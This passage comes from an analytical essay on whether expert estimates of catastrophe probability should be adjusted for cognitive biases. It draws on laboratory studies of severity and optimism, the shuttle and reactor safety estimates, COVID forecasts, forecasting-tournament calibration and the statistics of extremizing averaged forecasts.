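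People gave higher estimates for the deadly apples, although the grids were identical. Statistics in Harris (2009), *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, imply average differences of roughly 5, 3 and 3 percentage points in this experiment and two repetitions, which had 73, 100 and 227 internet volunteers after exclusions. Severity accounted for 9, 4 and 2 per cent of the variation between people, so its influence was small even in a task designed to isolate it.

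Two further studies found no effect. In these, a bomber low on fuel was about to lose its bomb over a landscape. Participants judged the chance that the bomb would land in a crowded city or, in the other version, in empty fields, and their estimates were about the same for both. Both studies are in Harris's doctoral thesis but not among the five in the published paper.

Harris thought the difference between the stories was control. The farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard, but nobody could do anything about the bomb. When someone can still act, an estimate that is too low may do much more harm than one that is too high. If a colleague is in hospital with meningitis, underestimating your own risk could lead you to ignore the first symptoms, while overestimating it leads to some worry and a visit to the doctor. Someone unsure of the exact probability might therefore choose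 a number on the high side.

Suppose someone looks at the half-yellow grid and thinks the share of yellow is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 60 per cent. If overestimating and underestimating are equally bad, the best answer is 50 per cent. If the person's beliefs stay the same but each point of underestimation is twice as bad as a point of overestimation, the best answer is 53.3 per cent, which has a two-thirds chance of being at or above the truth. The extra 3.3 points are about as much as participants added for the deadly apples.

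Two more experiments tested this explanation. In one, everyone read about deadly apples. Some participants learned that the farmer was considering an electric fence and wanted their estimate to help him decide, and others learned that he could do nothing more. The first group's estimates were about 3 points higher on average, with no difference on the grid that was mostly yellow. The second was about debris from air force training flights. The severe version, in which the debris would kill people in a town, led to higher estimates when the air force could still choose another site, but not when it had no alternative. The averages fitted the prediction, but the test of whether control changed the effect of severity was not statistically significant.

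If these participants overstated the probability because underestimating the risk of a bad event is worse than overestimating it, their estimates already include a margin for caution. Someone who adds a further margin because the outcome is terrible would be allowing for its severity twice.

### Optimism and wishful thinking

Other research suggests that people underestimate the likelihood of bad events, at least when the events would happen to them. In many surveys, people say they are less likely than the average person to fall ill or have an accident. Psychologists call this unrealistic optimism. At face value, it is a reason to raise estimates of danger.

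Harris argues that the optimism in the surveys may be only a statistical artefact. Suppose that a disease will strike 5 people in 100 and that everyone knows whether they will get it. Each person compares their own risk with the average on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). Ninety-five people answer −3 and five answer +3, so the average answer is −2.7. The group looks extremely optimistic, yet everyone has answered correctly. Real people know much less about their future, but many have some relevant knowledge, such as whether they smoke. Harris looked for optimism beyond this artefact in two studies and found none.

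Optimism also doesn't seem to grow as the event gets worse. Harris cites several studies that found no link between optimism and severity once they allowed for other influences, such as whether people had experienced the problem before. In one experiment that did find a link, participants believed they were being tested for a medical condition, and those who thought it was serious lost their optimism when the result was about to arrive.

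Wishful thinking is the separate claim that people think an event is more likely because they want it to happen. In a 1965 study, participants watched two lights flash and then judged which would flash next. They gave a higher probability to a flash that would win them 50 cents than to one that would lose them 50 cents, but they may have doubted that an experimenter would take their money. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu later collected about 1,300 judgments for their paper "The elusive wishful thinking effect" and found wishful thinking in only 30 per cent of them. Harris used the coloured displays again in four studies of good outcomes and found no effect. That fits the explanation that people overestimate bad events because underestimating them does more harm than overestimating them, since underestimating the chance of something pleasant is rarely dangerous.

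### What people choose and what they believe

People also seem to exaggerate small risks when they buy insurance, but they may know the odds and buy it because a large loss would hurt so much. Suppose someone pays £11 to insure against a 5 per cent chance of losing £100. The average loss is £5, so the buyer might appear to think the chance is 11 per cent. But a buyer who knows it is 5 per cent would still find the insurance worth buying if losing £100 would hurt twenty times as much as paying £11.

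A second explanation is probability weighting. According to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people choosing between risks give small probabilities more weight than their size warrants. The buyer may act as if 5 per cent were 11 per cent, but would still say "5 per cent" if asked. In many experiments on weighting, researchers tell participants the exact probabilities, so there is no mistaken belief to correct. An analyst who used a weighting curve to lower the nuclear panel's estimate would be treating a finding about choices as a finding about beliefs.

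Harris points out that a choice depends on both the probability of an outcome and how much the person values it, so the choice alone can't show which one is responsible. Guesses can also differ from what people believe about the odds. In a common experiment, participants guess whether they will draw a marked card from a deck, and they say yes more often when the marked card wins a prize. Later work suggests that they are guessing hopefully while keeping a realistic idea of the odds.

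### The size of the correction

The next table gives the main results on judged probability and frequency, and the change each would support to a stated estimate of 5 per cent. The participants were mostly students and internet volunteers, so the results may not apply to experts judging an event that has never happened before.

| Finding | Who and what task | Size | Change to 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
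| Rare causes of death overestimated | Students in the United States and Germany, yearly deaths | In Germany, 10 deaths drew an estimate of 45, but an estimate of 10 went with 61 deaths | No case for lowering it |
| Dramatic causes overestimated | People in three countries, yearly deaths | About 1 place in a ranking of 41, possibly zero | None |
| Severe outcomes judged likelier when someone could act | Internet volunteers, coloured grids | About 3 to 5 percentage points | Down, by an uncertain amount |
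| Desired outcomes judged likelier | Participants viewing similar displays | No effect found | None |

Only the severity effect supports a lower number, and it is hard to say how much lower. On the half-yellow grid, a difference of 3 points means 53 per cent instead of 50. A shift of a = −0.12 corrects that and would lower the nuclear panel's 5 per cent to 4.5 per cent. But in the second orchard study the difference was almost the same on all three grids, including the one with less than 5 per cent yellow. If severity adds 3 points at any level, the panel's 5 per cent would fall to 2 per cent, and the superforecasters' 1 per cent would become negative.

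The answer scale probably accounts for some of this difficulty. Participants could answer only in multiples of 5 per cent, so a 3-point difference on the lowest grid could mean that about 60 per cent of them had picked the next answer up. Halving the odds gives 2.6 per cent, which lies between the two corrections, but the experiments can't show whether it is about right or several times too large. Testing that would require a grid with perhaps 1 yellow cell in 1,000 and a scale fine enough for people to report such a low probability.

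## Whether those findings apply to experts judging a first event

The volunteers in those experiments judged quantities that someone had already counted. The nuclear panel's experts knew their subject well, but they were judging a kind of war that has never happened, so no count exists. An analyst who wanted to lower their 5 per cent estimate because of the laboratory findings would have to show that whatever misled the volunteers also misleads experts.

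### What the experts share with the volunteers

Coverage might have distorted newspaper readers' estimates because they could remember real tornadoes and murders, but an expert on human extinction has no past cases to remember. If people judge likelihood by how easily examples come to mind, an event without examples should seem less likely than it is. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument about human extinction in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) and compares it with floods. Robert Kates found in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience" and treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about.

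Experts do have vivid substitutes for memories, though, and these could push their estimates up. People who study nuclear war know the Cuban Missile Crisis in detail, and Yudkowsky complains that media stories about AI cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. But Pachur found little sign that heavy coverage of real deaths distorted people's estimates, so showing that films and near misses distort experts' estimates would take separate evidence.

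Regression towards the middle is harder to apply to experts judging a first event. The volunteers judged 41 causes of death, some of which killed thousands of times as many people as others, and their errors pulled the estimates towards the middle of that range. A panel judging a single event has no such range. If the experts' answers are noisy, the remedy is to shrink them towards a base rate for that event, which data on botulism and heart disease can't provide.

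The severity effect is the most likely to apply. In the orchard experiments, people gave estimates a few points higher when the apples were deadly and someone could still act on the estimate. Experts on nuclear war usually write for governments that can act, so they have the same reason to estimate high. They are also much less certain than someone looking at a coloured grid, which leaves more room for severity to raise their estimates.

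To see how far caution could raise an estimate, suppose an expert thinks the true probability is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some limit, and that each point of underestimation is twice as bad as a point of overestimation. The expert's best answer is then two-thirds of the way up the range. If that answer is 5 per cent, the range runs to 7.5 per cent and its middle is 3.75 per cent. If underestimating is five times as bad, the middle is 3 per cent. The middle can never fall below 2.5 per cent, because even if the expert reports the top of the range, the middle is half that figure. On these assumptions, caution could justify at most the analyst's proposed halving, and only if the expert cared about nothing except avoiding an underestimate. Beliefs bunched near zero could justify a larger correction.

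The severity of extinction need not have an enormous effect on estimates, because people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the harm. In one study that Yudkowsky describes, people said they would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. He also suspects that people discuss the end of humanity more calmly than they would discuss a child's cancer, though his evidence is anecdotal. If he is right, severity may affect an extinction estimate less than it affected the estimate for the farmer's daughter.

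Unrealistic optimism, at least in the form that surveys measure, doesn't apply to extinction, because extinction would kill everyone and so no one's risk is lower than anyone else's. Optimism about one's own projects is more relevant. Psychology students finished their theses on average 22 days later than they had expected, and 7 days later than they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. Someone estimating the safety of a reactor or rocket that their own organisation built is in a similar position, unlike an outside critic.

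### The case for applying them anyway, and the case against

The best argument that the findings apply to these experts is that expertise gives little protection against bias when the question is unfamiliar. Yudkowsky cites a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges did. In another study, financial analysts judged unfamiliar stocks by a general feeling of liking or disliking, so "good" stocks seemed both safer and more profitable. With familiar stocks, they expected higher returns from the riskier ones, as economic theory predicts. An unprecedented catastrophe is about as unfamiliar as a subject can be, and nobody estimating its likelihood gets the daily feedback that weather forecasters do.

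In one study, doctors estimated the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients who had come in with a cough. Among the patients they rated most likely to have it, with an average estimate of 88 per cent, fewer than 20 per cent had the disease. This comes close to the evidence the analyst needs, because professionals overestimated a bad outcome, the data are grouped by the probability they stated, and missing a case of pneumonia is presumably worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. But random error in the estimates could produce much of the same gap. If pneumonia was uncommon among these patients, many of the highest estimates would be ones that random error had pushed up. The figure also covers only the top group, so it doesn't show whether the doctors' estimates of 5 per cent were too high.

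The main argument against applying the laboratory findings to these experts is that each bias is a gap between people's answers and a known count, and the gap depends on the task. In the causes-of-death study, changing the starting figure moved the point at which overestimates turned into underestimates. There is no reason to expect the gap to stay the same in a nine-hour survey about nuclear war.

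As with insurance, people can overreact to frightening risks without overestimating them. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2008) attribute such overreactions to "probability neglect", a failure to distinguish between high and low probabilities when emotions are strong. Someone might pay as much to prevent a 1 in 10,000 risk as a 1 in 100 risk, even while knowing which is more likely.

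Similar laboratory evidence can also support a correction in the opposite direction. In a 1977 experiment, people chose which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert gives odds of a million to one without accident statistics or a well-tested model, the true odds are probably more like 20 to 1, though he adds that this is not an exact conversion. Taken literally, this conversion would raise a one-in-a-million estimate of nuclear war to 4.8 per cent, almost exactly the panel's figure.

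That correction has the same weakness as the analyst's. The experiment offered two answers, so a person who knew nothing would have been right about half the time. The same person would usually be right in predicting that a particular disaster won't happen, because most disasters that someone could describe don't happen. An analyst who rejects Yudkowsky's conversion because the tasks differ can't consistently apply the findings about rare causes of death to nuclear war.

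The evidence is good enough to expect experts' estimates to be noisy and overconfident, but it doesn't establish that they are too high. Yudkowsky warns against using research on biases selectively, since someone who knows many biases can find one to blame for any conclusion they dislike. He would start with the facts of the case, because the psychology doesn't matter if there are no factual errors.

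### Imagination, motives and missing paths

Experts on unprecedented events also face difficulties that the volunteers didn't, such as imagining the event at all. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included two Nobel laureates, relied on a model built from past market behaviour. The model gave a negligible probability to the conditions that followed Russia's default that year, and the fund lost more than $500 million in a single day. Someone who imagines an unprecedented event in detail may instead overestimate its probability, because a detailed story can seem more plausible than a vague one. Yudkowsky points out that this also applies to reassuring stories, such as one in which a UN commission keeps a dangerous technology under control indefinitely.

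Experts may also care what the answer is. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, distinguish mistakes in reasoning from motivational biases, in which people's wishes influence their judgement. They consider all motivational biases hard to correct. An expert who favours a policy may shade the probabilities to support it, though Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found only anecdotal evidence of this. Environmental risk assessors often choose "conservative" figures on purpose, to be prudent, and sometimes do so at every step of a calculation. Doubling each of three probabilities, for example, makes their product eight times as large.

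Even the direction of such a bias can be unclear. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe both experts who make cautious estimates of harmful events and people who give undesirable events lower probabilities. An analyst who knows only that the nuclear panel dreads nuclear war therefore doesn't know which way to correct its estimate.

Career incentives can also affect experts' estimates. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) note that some experts thrive on media attention and may gain more from a striking prediction than an accurate one, while others fear for their reputations. They cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts who appeared more often in the media were more overconfident. Intelligence analysts, who have to answer for their forecasts, seem to be underconfident instead. In a study of more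 than 3,500 of their geopolitical forecasts, their probabilities were too close to 50 per cent. If the nuclear experts resemble these analysts, b should be above 1 and their 5 per cent estimate should come down, but if they resemble Tetlock's media experts, the estimate should probably go up.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend detecting such motives by offering the expert a hypothetical bet. Someone who says 5 per cent should be equally willing to take either side at odds of 19 to 1. If they strongly prefer one side, the number isn't what they believe. The test could work for a war that kills 10 million people. But nobody would be left to collect on a bet about extinction, so the expert has less reason to take the question seriously.

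Experts, like lay people, also think of only a small share of the ways something could happen and are too confident that their list is complete, according to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt. Physicists expected the American nuclear test Castle Bravo to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because of a reaction involving lithium-7 that they had not considered. Overlooking dangers makes an estimate too low, but experts can also overlook safeguards. Years of studying and running nuclear reactors revealed new ways for them to fail, such as leaking seals on the coolant pumps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) observed in its NUREG-1150 assessment that the same experience also revealed new ways to rescue a reactor after an accident had begun.

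### Shuttles and reactors

A few estimates of disasters that had not yet happened can now be compared with outcomes, and two of the best known were too low. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

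By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more was 39 per cent if the engineers' figure was right, and less than one in a million if the managers' figure was.

Hindsight may have helped the engineers, because Feynman collected their views after the accident. But some evidence didn't depend on anyone's intuition. NASA's range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights failed, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable estimate for mature designs, and he doubted that the technology of the time could achieve 1 in 1,000.

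The managers had treated earlier flights as proof of safety, much as people on flood plains treated earlier floods. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on previous flights without destroying a shuttle. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning.

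In an older example from nuclear power, the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, polled experts in 1957 on the chance of an accident in which a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. They put it at about one in a million per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

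The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, relied on three years of calculation instead of a poll. Its team used fault trees, diagrams that trace how failures of pumps, valves and operators could combine to cause an accident. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Commercial reactors of the types covered had then run for a combined total of only about 200 years, and no core had melted. The team thought it unlikely that they had missed an accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

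*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares such estimates with what happened later. In 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, there had been three to five accidents with core damage: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, which counts as one or three because three reactors melted. If the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year had been right, the expected number would have been 0.5 to 0.75, and the chance of three or more would have been 1 to 4 per cent. The observed rate was between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000, or four to ten times the estimate.

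That comparison is a little unfair to the 1975 team. Its accident probabilities had a margin of error of a factor of five either way, and 1 in 5,000 falls within it. The team also studied only American water-cooled reactors. Chernobyl's reactor was a different type, and the three meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent because a single tsunami caused them all. Three Mile Island is the only accident that counts among the plants the team studied. With one observed accident, the expected number over the same period could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6, so two estimates that differ by a factor of 200 could both be consistent with the record.

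The motives in both cases were fairly clear. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an article by the commission's historian, Tom Wellock, recounts that some officials wanted the 1975 study to prove that reactors were safe. Outside reviewers later praised the study's methods but criticised the "soothing tones" of its summary, which presented very low probabilities without their uncertainty. The accident at Three Mile Island then partly restored the study's reputation, because the team had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and both occurred there. Estimating how often such accidents would happen was much harder than identifying them.

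### Predictions of nuclear war and Ebola

Experts have also been far too pessimistic. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin (2020) points out in *How Dangerous?* that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since August 1945, despite many crises and even wars involving nuclear-armed countries.

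Snow and Morgenthau were wrong to be certain, but we can learn little from their failure about experts who give small probabilities. If Snow had said 30 per cent, a peaceful 1960s would still have been the more likely outcome, and nobody could now tell whether the right figure had been 30 per cent or 3. Their remarks were also public warnings, and Snow may have thought that a percentage would weaken his.

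The West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2014 was the largest on record, and forecasts of it were more precise. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published predictions, covering both experts' forecasts and model results. Only 37 per cent of the predictions were between half and one and a half times the actual number of deaths. Seven were best-case scenarios, and four of those still overestimated the death toll.

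### Early forecasts of COVID-19

Experts made errors in both directions early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 2,086 members of the public to predict how the pandemic would look at the end of the year. The table shows the median answers. The outcome for deaths is an official count, and the others are later estimates based on work at Imperial College London.

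| Question | Experts | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 |

The experts underestimated British deaths by a factor of 2.5, but they thought the virus was about twice as deadly worldwide as it turned out to be. They were also overconfident. They gave ranges that they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the truth, but only 36 to 57 per cent did, depending on the question. The public did worse on all four questions. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), a British survey from March of that year, similarly found that healthcare workers predicted better than everyone else but were still inaccurate, and that people generally underestimated the pandemic's scale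 and duration.

The public's answers show how a reasonable correction could have made an estimate less accurate. Multiplying its median estimates of British infections and of deaths per 1,000 infections gives 10,000 deaths, far below the true 75,346. Someone who knew that people exaggerate how deadly a new disease is might have replaced the median of 40 deaths per 1,000 infections with the correct 11.8. That would have lowered the estimate to 2,950 deaths, even further from the true number. The public's exaggeration of the death rate had partly offset its much larger underestimate of how far the virus would spread.

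American experts also did badly over short periods. In mid-March 2020, 18 specialists in modelling infectious diseases predicted how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. Their combined forecast gave an 80 per cent chance of a number between 10,500 and 81,500. The actual number was 139,061, higher than the maximum that 15 of the 18 had thought plausible. But their range for American deaths by the end of the year, 195,000 to 1.2 million, contained the actual figure of 379,705.

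All these forecasters already knew that a pandemic had started and had to judge its size, while the nuclear panel had to judge whether a war would happen at all. Errors in forecasting the size of an event don't directly show how much to correct a forecast of whether one will happen.

### Why famous cases cannot set the correction

An analyst could still calculate values of a from some of these cases by finding the log-odds shift that would make each estimate match the outcome. The next table applies those shifts to the nuclear panel's 5 per cent.

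| Estimate | Stated | Observed | 5 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, pneumonia in their most suspected cases | 88 per cent | Under 20 per cent | Under 0.2 per cent |
| NASA engineers, loss per flight | 1 in 100 | 2 in 135 | 7 per cent |
| Reactor Safety Study, core melt per reactor-year | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 17 to 34 per cent |
| NASA managers, loss per flight | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 135 | 99 per cent |

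Nobody would apply the last correction to the nuclear panel, and the others are not much better founded. The range from under 0.2 to 99 per cent is far wider than the disagreement between the panel's experts and its superforecasters. Averaging the four shifts wouldn't help, because these cases are not a fair sample of expert estimates. People remember the estimates made before *Challenger* and Fukushima because the disasters happened, and few would remember NASA's if no shuttle had ever broken up.

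Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show how much damage this kind of selection can do. They simulated 10,000 outcomes of a quantity such as economic growth, in which a third of the variation was predictable and the rest was chance. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance. Another always predicted the long-run average. The third, called the extremist, knew as much as the first but added 2.5 to every forecast, a huge exaggeration given that only one outcome in twenty was above 1.64. The table gives each forecaster's average squared error, so lower is better.

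| Forecaster | All outcomes | Only outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all the outcomes, the extremist is ten times worse than the best possible forecaster, but the extremist does better when judged only on the extreme ones. This is because an extreme outcome usually depends a lot on chance, which no forecaster could have predicted. When the outcome is 2, the best possible forecast averages only 0.67, so it appears 1.33 too low. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is slightly closer at 1.17 too high.

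The same thing happens with probabilities. Imagine 1,000 possible disasters, each with a true chance of 5 per cent, of which 50 occur. A careful forecaster says 5 per cent every time and an alarmist says 90 per cent. On the 50 disasters, the careful forecaster's average Brier score is 1.81 and the alarmist's is 0.02 (lower is better). Over all 1,000 cases, the averages are 0.095 and 1.54. Someone who looked only at the disasters would conclude that the 5 per cent forecasts were much too low, although they were exactly right.

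Collections of failed prophecies have the opposite fault, because they include only disasters that didn't happen. On those 950 cases, a forecaster who always gave a probability of zero would get a perfect score and beat a careful forecaster. A critic of alarmism who quotes Snow and Morgenthau is choosing from those 950 cases, just as someone who quotes NASA's managers is choosing from the 50 disasters that did happen.

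Forecasters who know how others will judge them may change what they say. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster who predicts a crisis gets the credit if it comes, and nobody checks the forecast if it doesn't. Lerch and colleagues give the example of economists who became famous for predicting the financial crisis of 2008. They also cite the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and the supreme court did not acquit the scientists until 2015. After a trial like that, an expert asked about the next danger has an obvious reason to give a higher estimate.

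Even specialists still select their cases this way. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites two comparisons of weather models, published in 2024 and 2026, that scored forecasts only on occasions when an extreme event had occurred. That method doesn't penalise false alarms, so it favours models that predict extremes too often.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome, as Bickel and Kim did with rain forecasts. For the nuclear panel, that would mean collecting every forecast of about 5 per cent that similar experts had made, including the forgotten ones about disasters that never happened, and counting how many of the events occurred. No one has such a collection for catastrophes. Forecasting tournaments produce one for smaller events, because their organisers record every forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

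## What forecasting tournaments show about small probabilities

In one large tournament, IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, paid several teams to forecast world events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of results from the winning team. The team's 2,860 forecasters made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date.

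### How well calibrated the forecasters were

For each forecast, Moore and colleagues took the outcome that the forecaster thought most likely and checked how often it happened. On average the forecasters were 65.4 per cent sure, and they were right 63.3 per cent of the time. They were overconfident by about 2 percentage points, or 3 per cent in the paper's summary. In a review of laboratory studies, the usual figure was 9 per cent.

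Training also reduced overconfidence. Telling students about bias had not improved their estimates of causes of death, but the trained forecasters spent an hour learning to think in probabilities, took a test and saw how well their confidence matched their answers. Overconfidence was 4.3 points among people who worked alone without the training, 2.0 points among those who worked alone with it, and 0.7 points among trained people who worked in teams.

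The errors were larger at the top of the scale. Forecasts made with 95 per cent confidence came true 90 per cent of the time. About one forecast in thirteen was made with complete certainty, and those came true only 84 per cent of the time.

Someone who is 95 per cent sure that an event won't happen gives it a 5 per cent chance. If these forecasts are wrong as often as the tournament's 95 per cent forecasts were, such events happen about 10 per cent of the time. On that evidence, the analyst should double the nuclear panel's 5 per cent instead of halving it.

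There are good reasons not to do that either. IARPA wanted hard questions, so it tried to leave out events with a chance below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent. A forecaster who said 5 per cent was therefore usually disagreeing with whoever had chosen the question, and some of those forecasters were bound to be wrong. Nobody screened the nuclear war question this way. The tournament's figures also describe individual forecasters, while the panel's 5 per cent is the median of 110 people's estimates.

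The tournament's questions were open for 114 days on average, compared with about twenty years for the panel's questions. Very confident forecasts did worst when people made them soon after a question opened, which is some reason to distrust confident forecasts about the distant future.

### Why averaged forecasts improve when pushed outwards

Individual forecasters were slightly overconfident, but averages of many people's forecasts tend to be underconfident. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) attributes this underconfidence partly to random error near the ends of the probability scale, which raises the mean of a set of low forecasts but does not change the median.

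The other explanation also applies to the median. Each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and is cautious about the rest. If ten people each say 60 per cent, each for a different and unrelated reason, someone who knew all ten reasons should be much more than 60 per cent sure, but the average of the ten answers is still 60 per cent.

Tournament data support this. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) reviews work on the same IARPA tournament. The best value of b for averaged forecasts was generally above 1, though in some cases it was below 1. It was smaller for experts than for non-experts, and smaller for medians than for means.

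A b above 1 lowers any estimate under 50 per cent, which seems to support the analyst, but 50 per cent is not always the right point to push away from. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10 per cent of days. A 40 per cent forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30 per cent one, although it is closer to 50. Extremizing should move a forecast away from the base rate, because that is where everyone started before looking at their own evidence.

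Combining two identical low estimates can give a result well below or well above them, depending on the base rate the experts started from. Suppose two experts start from the same base rate, look at entirely separate evidence and both arrive at 5 per cent. If the base rate was 10 per cent, each has found evidence that roughly halves the odds, from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 19, and applying both pieces of evidence gives 2.4 per cent. If the base rate was 1 per cent, each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 5.2, and applying both gives 21.5 per cent.

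If the two experts had looked at the same evidence, the second would add no information and the answer would stay at 5 per cent. Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that experts often have similar training and use similar models, which weakens the case for extremizing and can even reverse it. Specialists in nuclear war have mostly read about the same crises and false alarms, so the panel's 110 answers contain far fewer than 110 separate pieces of evidence.

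The reversal is common in practice. In the published version of that work, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the method made the average less extreme in 18 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the data. This happened much more often when forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. The first version tested the method on loan defaults and defective used cars, which both have plenty of past cases for estimating a base rate.

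An analyst may also be tempted to choose b to get a preferred result. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the factor is one more number for the analyst to set. Han and Budescu give an example from 2001, when two professional forecasters predicted the same year's inflation in the euro area. The b that would have made the forecast most accurate was 0.62 for one and 3.91 for the other. Both values could be calculated only after the outcome was known. Such differences average out over thousands of forecasts, but the nuclear panel made only one.

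*Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* describes a way to combine forecasts without a record for each forecaster. If forecasters disagree more than differences in their evidence would explain, the method treats the excess as noise. It beat simple averaging on forecasts from a four-year tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies. The nuclear experts' disagreements would be harder to separate into noise and differences in evidence, because many are about how escalation works.

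### Stretching a rule beyond its data

The next table applies the recalibration rule with a equal to 0 and two values of b. A b of 0.75 roughly converts the tournament's 95 per cent forecasts to 90 per cent, the share of them that came true. A b of 1.5 is only an illustration of the kind of extremizing that improves averaged forecasts.

| Stated | With b = 0.75 | With b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 58 per cent | 65 per cent |
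| 10 per cent | 16 per cent | 3.6 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 3.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 0.003 per cent |

The choice of b hardly matters at 60 per cent, but at 0.1 per cent the two results differ by a factor of about 180. Most of the data that determine b come from the middle of the scale, so a small error there becomes a very large one at the bottom.

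We also have little reason to think the line stays straight. In Moore and colleagues' data it had bent by the end of the scale, since people who were certain were right less often than people who were 95 per cent sure. No value of b can reproduce that. The line corrects a stated 0.1 per cent to 0.6 per cent, but if forecasters who say 0.1 per cent are like those who say zero, the corrected figure should be nearer 16 per cent.

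Horse racing has many more outcomes at long odds than any forecasting tournament. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a study of more than 20,000 races in which the betting odds overstated the chances of unlikely winners and understated those of likely ones. This is the right kind of evidence for the analyst, because the probabilities are set before the results are counted. But bets reflect preferences as well as judgements, and some people like the chance of a large win for a small stake. Le also mentions unequal information among bettors and the way markets set prices as possible causes of this bias. None of these would affect an expert answering a survey about nuclear war.

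Recalibration works when there are many scored questions. Developers of AI forecasting systems now use the same rule, which they call Platt scaling. Applying it to AI systems' answers in two quarterly tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus improved their average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The gain was small but reliable, and it came from questions much like those the systems would face next.

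### How many questions it would take

Suppose a group of forecasters gives many different events a small probability and none of them happens. If each event has a chance p and they are independent, the chance that none of n events happens is

(1 − p)^n

If n independent events each have probability p, the chance that none of them occurs falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. So after n forecasts without a single event, one can rule out rates above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes about 300 questions, and ruling out 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

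Those are the easy cases. An analyst who wants to halve an estimate has to show that the true rate is closer to half the stated rate than to the stated rate itself, which is harder because some of the events will still happen at half the rate. The last column of the table shows how many questions would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a stated rate is twice the true one.

| Stated probability | Questions needed to rule it out if nothing happens | Questions needed to detect that it is twice the true rate |
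|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 | about 400 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | about 2,000 |
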